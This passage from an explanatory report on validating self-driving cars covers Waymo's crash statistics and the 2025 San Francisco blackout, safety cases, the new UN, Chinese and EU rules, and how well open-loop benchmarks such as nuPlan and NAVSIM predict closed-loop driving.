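| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's researchers calculate human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, since two human drivers who hit each other have each had a crash. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the wrong unit would badly distort the comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*,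 a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies the same approach to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

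The 95% reduction in the most serious crashes corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 at the human rate. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, allowing only for chance. That range excludes other errors, such as those from the benchmark not adjusting for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also lists a crash as unknown in this category if it can't get a police report in time.

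Even so, the advantage is too large for such errors to explain easily. It has also carried over from city to city. Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, yet Waymo's rate was 65% below the local human rate in Los Angeles and 71% to 90% below it in the other four cities. This partly answers Koopman, though none of these cities gets much snow.

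Waymo's results are weakest for front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Injury crashes of this type were down only 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total of about 183. They include cases where another vehicle runs into the Waymo car, and NAVSIM's PDM Score does not count most collisions of that kind.

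Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because, it says, splitting them would leave too little data on each. If a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number over its first 50 million miles would rise from about 0.5 to about 1, which is too small a difference to detect.

Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 273 million miles required by the rule of three, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths and uses the national fatality rate. For fatal crashes, Waymo refers readers to its simulated reconstructions from Chandler, so the evidence on deaths still depends partly on a simulator.

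The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in four cities. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for the robotaxis, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The researchers first discarded about a quarter of the reported robotaxi crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor for a police report. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and that Austin was the only city where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they run to June 2026 and leave out minor crashes, so the two results don't contradict each other.

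We can't learn much about other companies from either study. Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and adds that, even if they were true, they wouldn't apply to anyone else's cars.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but when the software has low confidence, the car sends a request to a remote human agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

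For several hours this caused no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In all, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

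In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records weren't designed for this purpose, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

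A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 20 remote agents can each answer one request a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and blocking others, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an agent.

The individual cars mostly coped with the dark signals, crossing more than 7,000 that day according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so one car tested at one dark junction would probably have passed. nuPlan, CARLA and HUGSIM all test one planner at a time and have no remote agents, so none of them could have produced this failure. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

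Earlier road experience had also been misleading. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. This closely resembles Koopman's warning about growing fleets. He told Fortune (2025) that the cause was a failure of operational management, not a fault in the cars' software. There had already been trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it during another emergency without an effective response.

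Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from cars about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It told the commission that the event raised no safety issue that new rules would need to address. The city disagrees and wants the state to require emergency plans that companies test in exercises and update as their fleets grow.

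Crash records omit harms such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman call lower crash and death rates "table stakes", the minimum a company needs before people will consider the rest of its record.

### A safety case for passing a stopped van

A safety case is a written argument that links a developer's claims to evidence. It applies to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

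For example, a developer might claim that its car handles vehicles stopped in its lane without unreasonable risk on dry city streets with speed limits up to 35 miles per hour. The argument for this claim might have five parts, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test scenes resemble the stopped vehicles the car will meet | Counts of such encounters in road logs, by street type and time of day |
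| The car detects them early enough | Detection distances from real sensor data, by day and by night |
| The planner passes safely or waits | Collision rate in closed-loop simulation, on scenes kept out of training |
| The simulated results hold for the real car | The same manoeuvres on a test track, compared with the simulation |
| A car that can't get past receives help in time | Remote agents' response times at the planned fleet size, including in emergencies |

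A benchmark score could be used as evidence about the planner. A collision rate is more useful here than a combined score such as the PDM Score, but it still needs interpreting. Suppose the planner hits the van in 2 of 10,000 simulated runs, a success rate of 99.98%. If the car meets a stopped vehicle every ten miles, it will have 100,000 encounters in a million miles and, at the same rate, 20 collisions. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes over that distance, so even if most of the 20 are scrapes, 99.98% may not be good enough.

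This calculation works only if the simulated vans are as difficult as real ones, so it can't use a failure rate from Bench2Drive's deliberately difficult routes. A developer could still use that rate to compare two versions of a planner, or to find a weakness that the safety case must address. A bad result on relevant scenes is strong evidence against the claim, but a good result supports only one part of the argument.

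The San Francisco failure belongs in the last row of the table. If a safety case states an assumption such as "agents answer within 30 seconds", a reviewer can ask whether it will still be true with ten times as many cars, even if nobody writing the case thought of a citywide power cut.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses the evidence. A long document can also seem more rigorous than it is. Waymo says it checks every new software and hardware configuration against acceptance criteria before release, and that independent analysis through the safety case examines whether this process is appropriate. After release, it uses its crash record to check the process. The low crash rates are a good sign that the process has worked for collisions, but they are little help in judging whether it covers cases where a car blocks an ambulance.

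### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules are set out in two documents with closely matching technical requirements, because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members write shared requirements into their own national law.

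Both rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and show, through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, so a simulator score alone isn't enough. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a stricter standard than matching an average that includes drunk drivers.

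The rules also cover the quality of the tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains that authorities would judge whether simulators and other test environments are suitable, and could demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests. A late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. This partly meets Sifakis's demand that developers state the conditions behind their simulated miles, though it doesn't supply a theory of coverage.

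Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

The global technical regulation was officially established on 24 June, when twelve members, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But it binds manufacturers only after a country adopts it through its own rulemaking, according to Sidley.

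Much also depends on how authorities interpret phrases such as "unreasonable risk". The guidance meant to help them is still a draft, which could be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The first versions of the rules also leave remote assistance for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so they don't yet cover the part of the system that failed in San Francisco. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but described them as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

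### China and the European Union

China and the EU have more specific rules of their own.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Safety case, three kinds of testing, monitoring |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but needs national rules to take effect | Closely matches Regulation No. 185 |
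| China's GB 44721-2026 | Issued in August 2026, in force from 1 July 2027 | Builds on the UN draft, with more detailed requirements |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in 2026 | In force | Approval of vehicle types, with listed test scenarios |

China's standard will be mandatory. Sifakis prefers China's approach, in which regulators write rules and test for compliance, to the American practice, in which manufacturers publish their own mileage figures. He accepts that China's approach may slow development.

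The EU has allowed driverless vehicles since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves in designated areas. These cars may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid hitting anything that crosses or blocks their path. Testers place a small object behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and send moving objects, some hidden at first, across the car's path.

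Traffic in a car park is slow and confined enough for a regulator to list many of the dangers, so this test comes closer to the coverage Sifakis wants than a test for open streets could. The list still has a weakness, because the manufacturer specifies the smallest object the car has to detect.

### The developers' reply

Developers answer that road testing alone is too slow and too dangerous. Koopman's own argument about software updates supports them on speed. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. At five million miles a week, a single software version would need about a year to cover 273 million miles, and engineers would normally replace it long before then.

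Road testing is also dangerous. On public roads, testers can learn how a new version responds to a child running out from behind a van only when a child actually does so. Crash records also come too late to protect the people in those crashes, including those hurt in Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes.

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing a system only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the system is slightly safer, and by Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing a slightly lower death rate would take billions of miles of driving.

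The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Sifakis doesn't want developers to give up simulation, and the Caocao project he advises checks simulated tests of passenger pick-up and drop-off against tests with real cars. Waymo publishes its road record and uses it to check the judgements it made before release. The two sides still disagree about how much a simulated result should count before anyone has compared it with a real car's result.

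## Do scores on recorded drives predict closed-loop driving?

Open-loop tests need little enough computing to run on every new version of a planner, but they only help developers choose between versions if planners that score well on recordings also tend to drive well. Researchers have checked this by scoring the same planners on both open-loop and closed-loop tests, nearly always using a simulator for the closed-loop test. Their results range from a reversed ranking to a correlation of about 0.9, depending on what the open-loop score measures and which planners they compare.

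### Forty-five steering networks in CARLA

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA from camera images. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. A privileged expert controlled the throttle and brake. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then tested it on 25 trips in a town and weather that were not in its training data.

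Among the half of the networks with the lowest squared error, the correlation between that error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 (ignoring the minus sign, since lower error should mean more completed trips). With 25 trips, chance alone can shift a success rate by about ten percentage points, which weakens any correlation. But for the same trips, the correlation rose to 0.54 when the team used recordings in which they had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they used images from side-facing cameras. A side camera records roughly what a car would see after turning out of line, so these tests included some of the views that state drift leads to.

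A network's average error can hide the mistakes that make it crash. Of two networks with similar average errors, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The direction of small errors matters too. If one network alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right, and another always steers one degree too far left, both have the same squared error. At 10 metres per second on a straight road, the first car wobbles, but the second drifts about 1.3 metres to the left in two seconds.

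Codevilla and colleagues also calculated the error from the forward-facing camera in other ways, still using that camera alone. Absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than squared error does, had a correlation of 0.61. Counting how often a network confused left, right and straight on gave 0.65. A similar measure, which counts a decision as wrong if its error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's steering angle, gave 0.64. It identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons between networks, against 6 of 12 for squared error. Adding up errors over successive moments did not help, even though it should reveal the car that always steers left.

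### Better forecasts and worse driving on nuPlan

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues published nuPlan results that cast more doubt on open-loop testing. nuPlan's open-loop score combines position and heading errors over eight seconds, and falls to zero in any scene where the error is too large.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
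| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| UrbanDriver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |

Of these six planners, the three with the best open-loop scores have the three worst closed-loop scores. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77 with reactive traffic and −0.89 with replayed traffic. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

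PDM-Open is a small network that uses only the lane's centreline and the car's own recent motion. It predicts the human path well, but in a closed loop its small errors build up until the car leaves the road. A rule-based planner may pick a different lane from the human and drive safely in it, but this counts as a large error in open-loop scoring.

The scores of six such different planners could differ for many reasons, so the changes Dauner and colleagues made to single planners are better evidence. Cutting the IDM planner's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 77 to 54. The network they added to PDM-Closed for the competition doubled its open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

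### How a planner without cameras matched UniAD

A planner can also score well on distance from the human path without perceiving its surroundings. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a small network called Ego-MLP and tested it on nuScenes. Its only inputs are the car's ego status (speed, acceleration and turning motion) and a command to go left, right or straight. The VAD and UniAD versions in the table receive camera images as well as ego status.

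| Planner | Average displacement error (m) | Plans that hit an obstacle (%) | Plans that hit the edge of the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

The planner VAD had learned to rely mainly on the car's motion. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it detected nothing, yet its average error rose by only nine centimetres. Halving the speed reported to VAD, with the images intact, raised the error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres.

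This shortcut works because the car's motion already contains the human driver's reaction to the scene. For example, a driver who sees a red light might be travelling at 10 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second. A planner that simply continues this motion will place the car 21 metres ahead after three seconds, close to where the driver will be, without detecting the light. In a closed loop, the motion comes from the planner's own decisions. If the planner hasn't started to brake, the car's speed and acceleration contain no sign of the light, so a planner that simply continues its motion will not stop.

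An experiment by Dauner and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave the car's past motion to a version of PDM-Open that had no centreline, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38.

The table's last column shows the share of plans that hit the edge of the road. Li and colleagues added this measure because the usual nuScenes scores ignored road edges. It reveals a weakness in Ego-MLP and in UniAD's final correction step. That step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% of plans but raised the share that hit the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%. The new measure is also flawed, because a planner can do well on it by barely moving.

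The shortcut is less useful in harder scenes than in the mostly straight driving of nuScenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end planners in both open and closed loop on a benchmark with more varied driving. AD-MLP, the forerunner of Ego-MLP, had the largest displacement error and also drove worst. Displacement error was still unreliable for ranking the top planners, since VAD had the lowest error but UniAD drove best, completing 47% of its routes.

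### Scoring what the plan would do

The PDM Score (PDMS) measures a plan's outcome instead of its distance from the human path. In the 83-planner comparison by Cao and colleagues, a score of this kind correlated at 0.83 with closed-loop performance, even when it was computed from a single plan per scene. Displacement error and nuPlan's older open-loop score barely correlated with it. The poor results on nuPlan in 2023 therefore came largely from the choice of score, not just from testing on recordings.

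The 83 planners were less varied than their number suggests. Most were versions of four designs, including 24 of UrbanDriver and 15 of PDM-Closed, and others just continued the car's current motion. Almost any sensible score separates PDM-Closed from a planner that never responds to traffic, and easy comparisons like this raise the correlation.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, took another approach, which needs no labelled objects or maps. They kept the distance from the human's action but gave more weight to errors in scenes where the planner was unsure. For one type of error, the uncertainty-weighted error is:

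UWE = average over all scenes of (u^γ × error)

The team finds u by running the planner several times on the same scene, with different random parts of its network switched off each time, and calculating the variance of its outputs. The exponent γ controls how strongly uncertainty counts. The full score is a weighted sum of several types of error.

Suppose a planner's steering error is 0.1 in each of two scenes. In the first, five runs give steering values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10, with a variance of 0.00004. In the second, they give −0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.068. If γ is 0.5, the second error counts about 41 times as much as the first. The idea is that a planner whose steering varies this much between runs is likely to fail when it drives through the scene.

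Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of TransFuser on CARLA's Longest6 routes, which average 1.5 kilometres. The new measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, 0.08 higher than any earlier measure they tried. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks. The two best measures from 2018 had weaker correlations on these harder routes, 0.56 and 0.22. PDMS also predicted driving less well than it had on nuPlan, so its success there was probably partly due to nuPlan's similar scoring terms. But the 0.69 may also be inflated, because the team optimised the weights in the formula and because some variants drove with 10% to 30% of their network switched off, which made the differences between planners unusually large.

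The tests also included two small real vehicles. Indoors, a small robot drove past traffic lights and moving toys, and the new measure predicted its performance best. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car followed a longer course over uneven ground with pedestrians crossing. There, the new measure predicted success rate best, but the ordinary error in steering and speed predicted the Driving Score better. Neither vehicle has the weight, stopping distance or sensors of a full-size car.

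### Eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The most quoted recent figure is a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS on NAVSIM and the Driving Score on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues found using published results for eight end-to-end planners.

| Planner | PDMS | Rank | Driving Score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
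| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

The formula for n planners whose squared differences add up to D is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6D / (n × (n² − 1))

Here D and n are both 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/504, or 0.905, which matches the published figure. The relationship is unlikely to be pure chance, but with a sample of only eight, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

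Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which have the same ranks on both benchmarks. Without them, D is still 8 but n is 5, and the correlation falls to 0.60. A developer would most want to tell the remaining five apart, but with so few planners, a correlation of 0.60 could easily arise by chance.

Wang and colleagues also compared individual parts of PDMS with the Driving Score. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 and avoiding collisions 0.45, so they call progress the strongest single predictor. With eight planners, the plausible range is roughly 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. These ranges overlap too much to support that ranking. The collision scores also all fall between 97.8 and 99.5, so small differences decide the order. A simpler formula that multiplies the scores for collisions, road boundaries and progress has the same 0.90 correlation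 as the full PDMS, and so does the product of just the last two, but eight planners are too few to show which formula is best.

SafeDrive is the main exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and loses points in CARLA for being slow, but the evidence for this is weak. The results they used follow Bench2Drive's own rules, which leave the slow-driving penalty out of the Driving Score. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), the two planners that overtake it in the CARLA ranking.

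The eight results come from different papers, and the planners differ in their sensors and image-processing networks. The same planner's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs, more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Developers usually train a design separately for each benchmark, on real recordings for NAVSIM and on CARLA data for Bench2Drive. The correlation is therefore better evidence about whether a good design does well on both benchmarks than about whether one trained planner's NAVSIM score predicts its own closed-loop driving.

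Displacement error again predicted closed-loop driving poorly. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the Driving Score for seven planners, but the ranks in their table give −0.14. Both correlations are too weak to justify ranking planners by displacement error.

### One design at different sizes

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) avoided most of these differences in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* by comparing planners of a single design. They trained models of increasing size on up to 447,000 hours of driving. The open-loop loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the recorded movements, fell steadily as they used more computing power. They then gave each model the same brief extra training to follow a route and tested it in 30-second simulations with a mixture of replayed and learned traffic.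 The number of failed simulations also fell steadily as computing power increased.

This is good evidence that when a planner of this design scores better on recorded drives, it also drives better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between the two partly because they compared planners with different designs, sizes and training goals. Wang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the relationship doesn't hold across designs, but Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one design, so their experiment can't show that.

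However, their definition of failure makes agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results more likely. A simulation counts as a failure if the planner causes a collision, travels much further than the human driver did, or travels much less far. Two of the three kinds of failure therefore measure similarity to human driving, which the open-loop loss also measures. Counting only collisions would be a stricter test of whether that loss predicts closed-loop driving.

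### Ranking planners and measuring safety

Open-loop scores are most useful for comparing versions of one planner, when the scenes can't be handled by continuing the car's current motion and the score checks for collisions and road departures. For planners of different designs, a large gap on NAVSIM probably indicates which one drives better in closed loop, but a small gap doesn't. For example, SafeDrive leads VADv2 by 2.3 points in PDMS, the NAVSIM score, but trails it by 9.4 in the closed-loop Driving Score. Several of the leading NAVSIM planners are now less than a point apart, and training planners on the score makes such gaps harder to interpret.

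The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls NAVSIM-style scores proxy evidence. It recommends reporting at least one score on real recordings and one closed-loop test in reactive traffic, which is sensible advice for choosing a planner.

Even an open-loop score that ranked planners perfectly wouldn't measure how safe they are. Suppose three planners crash in 1%, 2% and 4% of drives. If each crashed ten times as often, their ranking would stay the same, and so would its correlation with any open-loop score. SparseDriveV2 has the highest Driving Score of the eight planners but failed 30% of its Bench2Drive routes.

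The missing experiment is to score a set of trained planners on recordings and then drive the same planners, without retraining, in full-size cars. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues called for a study with physical vehicles, and in 2025, Aich and colleagues still listed full-size cars as future work. Ideally, several of the planners would be of similar quality, and testers would repeat the same staged events with each planner on a closed track.

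Such a study would be large but possible. Testers would need about 430 runs per planner to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails 5% of the events from one that fails 10%. Ten planners would take 4,300 runs, or about 360 hours at five minutes a run. Distinguishing failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, which are closer to the rates that matter on public roads, would take about a hundred times as many runs.

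## Do the benchmarks test unfamiliar scenes or memory?

A planner can score well because it handles new situations, or because the test closely resembles its training data. Around 2020, two planners trained in one CARLA town finished almost every trip in a second town, which suggested they could cope with new places. On roundabouts, which the training town lacked, the same two designs succeeded on only 8% and 20% of trips. These figures come from *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CARNOVEL, a benchmark of unfamiliar roads.

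### One town for training, roundabouts for the test

All of CARNOVEL's training data come from Town01, where CARLA's rule-based autopilot drove the car. The tests include seven oddly angled turns, four hills and five roundabouts, none of which occur in the training data. A planner attempts each one ten times from varied starting conditions. A trip succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an infraction.

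Filos and colleagues also wanted planners to detect when they could not handle a scene. Their detection score is the correlation between a planner's uncertainty and its infractions, measured over four-second windows. The recovery score is the share of manoeuvres a planner completes in new scenes where planners that ignore uncertainty fail. The adaptation score is the rise in a planner's success rate as an expert supplies more demonstrations during the test.

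Their own method is robust imitative planning, which the Shifts baselines later used. Each copy k of its network estimates how likely an expert would be to take path y in scene x, written q_k(y | x). The copies mostly agree in familiar scenes because they learned from the same examples. Nothing in training makes them agree about a roundabout, so the method measures their disagreement as a variance across the copies:

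u(y) = Var[log q_k(y | x)]

The method also uses the copies to choose a path. Suppose three copies give two possible paths these log-likelihoods, where a higher number (closer to zero) means a more likely path:

| Path | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the central island | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Around the island | −4 | −5 | −3 | −4.0 | −5 | 0.7 |

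A planner with only the first copy would drive over the island. Averaging the copies would also select that path, by a small margin. The worst-case version scores each path by its lowest value across the copies and goes around the island.

| Success rate (%) | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy (DIM) | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Several copies, trusting the most optimistic | 69 | 75 | 6 |
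| Several copies, average | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Several copies, worst case | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The best result on roundabouts, 42%, is 21 successes in 50 trips. That is only two more than averaging achieved, too small a difference on CARNOVEL to show which method is better. The lead over the optimistic version is much larger. That version also uses several copies of the network, so the gain comes from accounting for disagreement among the copies, not just from having more of them.

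A privileged planner in the same comparison received exact object positions from the simulator but still failed on every roundabout and succeeded on only 3% of the odd turns, so better perception would not have solved the problem.

To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and measured its uncertainty four seconds before each crash. The variance gave useful warning of a crash, but the likelihood from a single network did not. In another experiment, the autopilot provided a demonstration whenever the variance passed a threshold, and the planner was retrained on these demonstrations. Its success rate on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, although this kind of retraining can make a network forget earlier learning.

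Copies trained on the same data can also share a mistake. They then agree on a bad plan, and the variance stays low. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) therefore checks separately whether the scene is unfamiliar and whether the plan is uncertain, and treats a confident plan in an unfamiliar scene as unsafe.

CARNOVEL's main weakness is that it has no familiar versions of its tasks for comparison. A roundabout is new to these planners, but it may also be harder than an ordinary junction, and the success rate doesn't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

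### interPlan's eighty edited scenes

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, looked for difficult situations on real streets. They first examined the 51 runs in Val14, the standard nuPlan test set, in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored below 60.

The simulation was at fault in more than half of these runs (28). In some, the car started too close to an obstacle, and in others a simulated driver ran a red light. Another 13 involved basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten ended in collisions with pedestrians who could not react, or with cars that don't respond to a vehicle merging from the next lane. A low score on nuPlan is therefore a poor way to find unfamiliar scenes.

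The team instead built interPlan by editing nuPlan scenes. They added roadworks, parked vehicles, stopped buses and crashed cars. They also placed pedestrians at spots such as bus stops and had them step out as the ego vehicle approached, always leaving the planner a chance to react. In other scenes, they moved the destination so that the ego vehicle has to change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some surrounding drivers give way early, and others react only once the ego vehicle is fully in their lane.

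interPlan uses nuPlan's score with a few changes. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0, and completed lane changes earn credit. The penalty for driving on the wrong side no longer applies where the only way past is through the oncoming lane.

PDM-Closed fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan but still beat the other existing planners. The best learned planners scored 25, and UrbanDriver fell from 50 to 4. Only one of the eight planners scored above zero at the accident sites.

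PDM-Closed never trained on recordings, so memorised scenes can't explain the drop in its score. It dropped because its rules don't include lane changes. Even 42 is too high, because more than half of that total comes from the lane-change scenes, where it scored 62 without ever reaching the required lane.

The benchmark is also small, with 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types. PDM-Closed's score of 9 for overtaking, for example, comes from the one scene that had no oncoming traffic. The choice of scenes could shift a planner's average by roughly ten points either way. Hallgarten and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with each of three language models, which chose the manoeuvre, and the combinations scored 53, 48 and 40. The sample is too small to establish that the apparent improvement in the first result is real.

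### Fail2Drive's matched pairs

One way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty is to drive the same route twice and change one thing. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) includes 100 such pairs in CARLA's Town13, with routes averaging 219 metres. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the road in the familiar version and an animal crosses at the same place in the unfamiliar version. The road, starting positions and traffic setup stay the same.

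The shifted routes cover 17 new types of scenario. Some require the car to steer around or brake for an unfamiliar object. Others require unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. The rest contain distractions that the planner should ignore, such as roadworks beside the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

The team tested seven learned planners three times each, along with a rule-based expert.

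| Planner | Success, familiar routes (%) | Success, shifted routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
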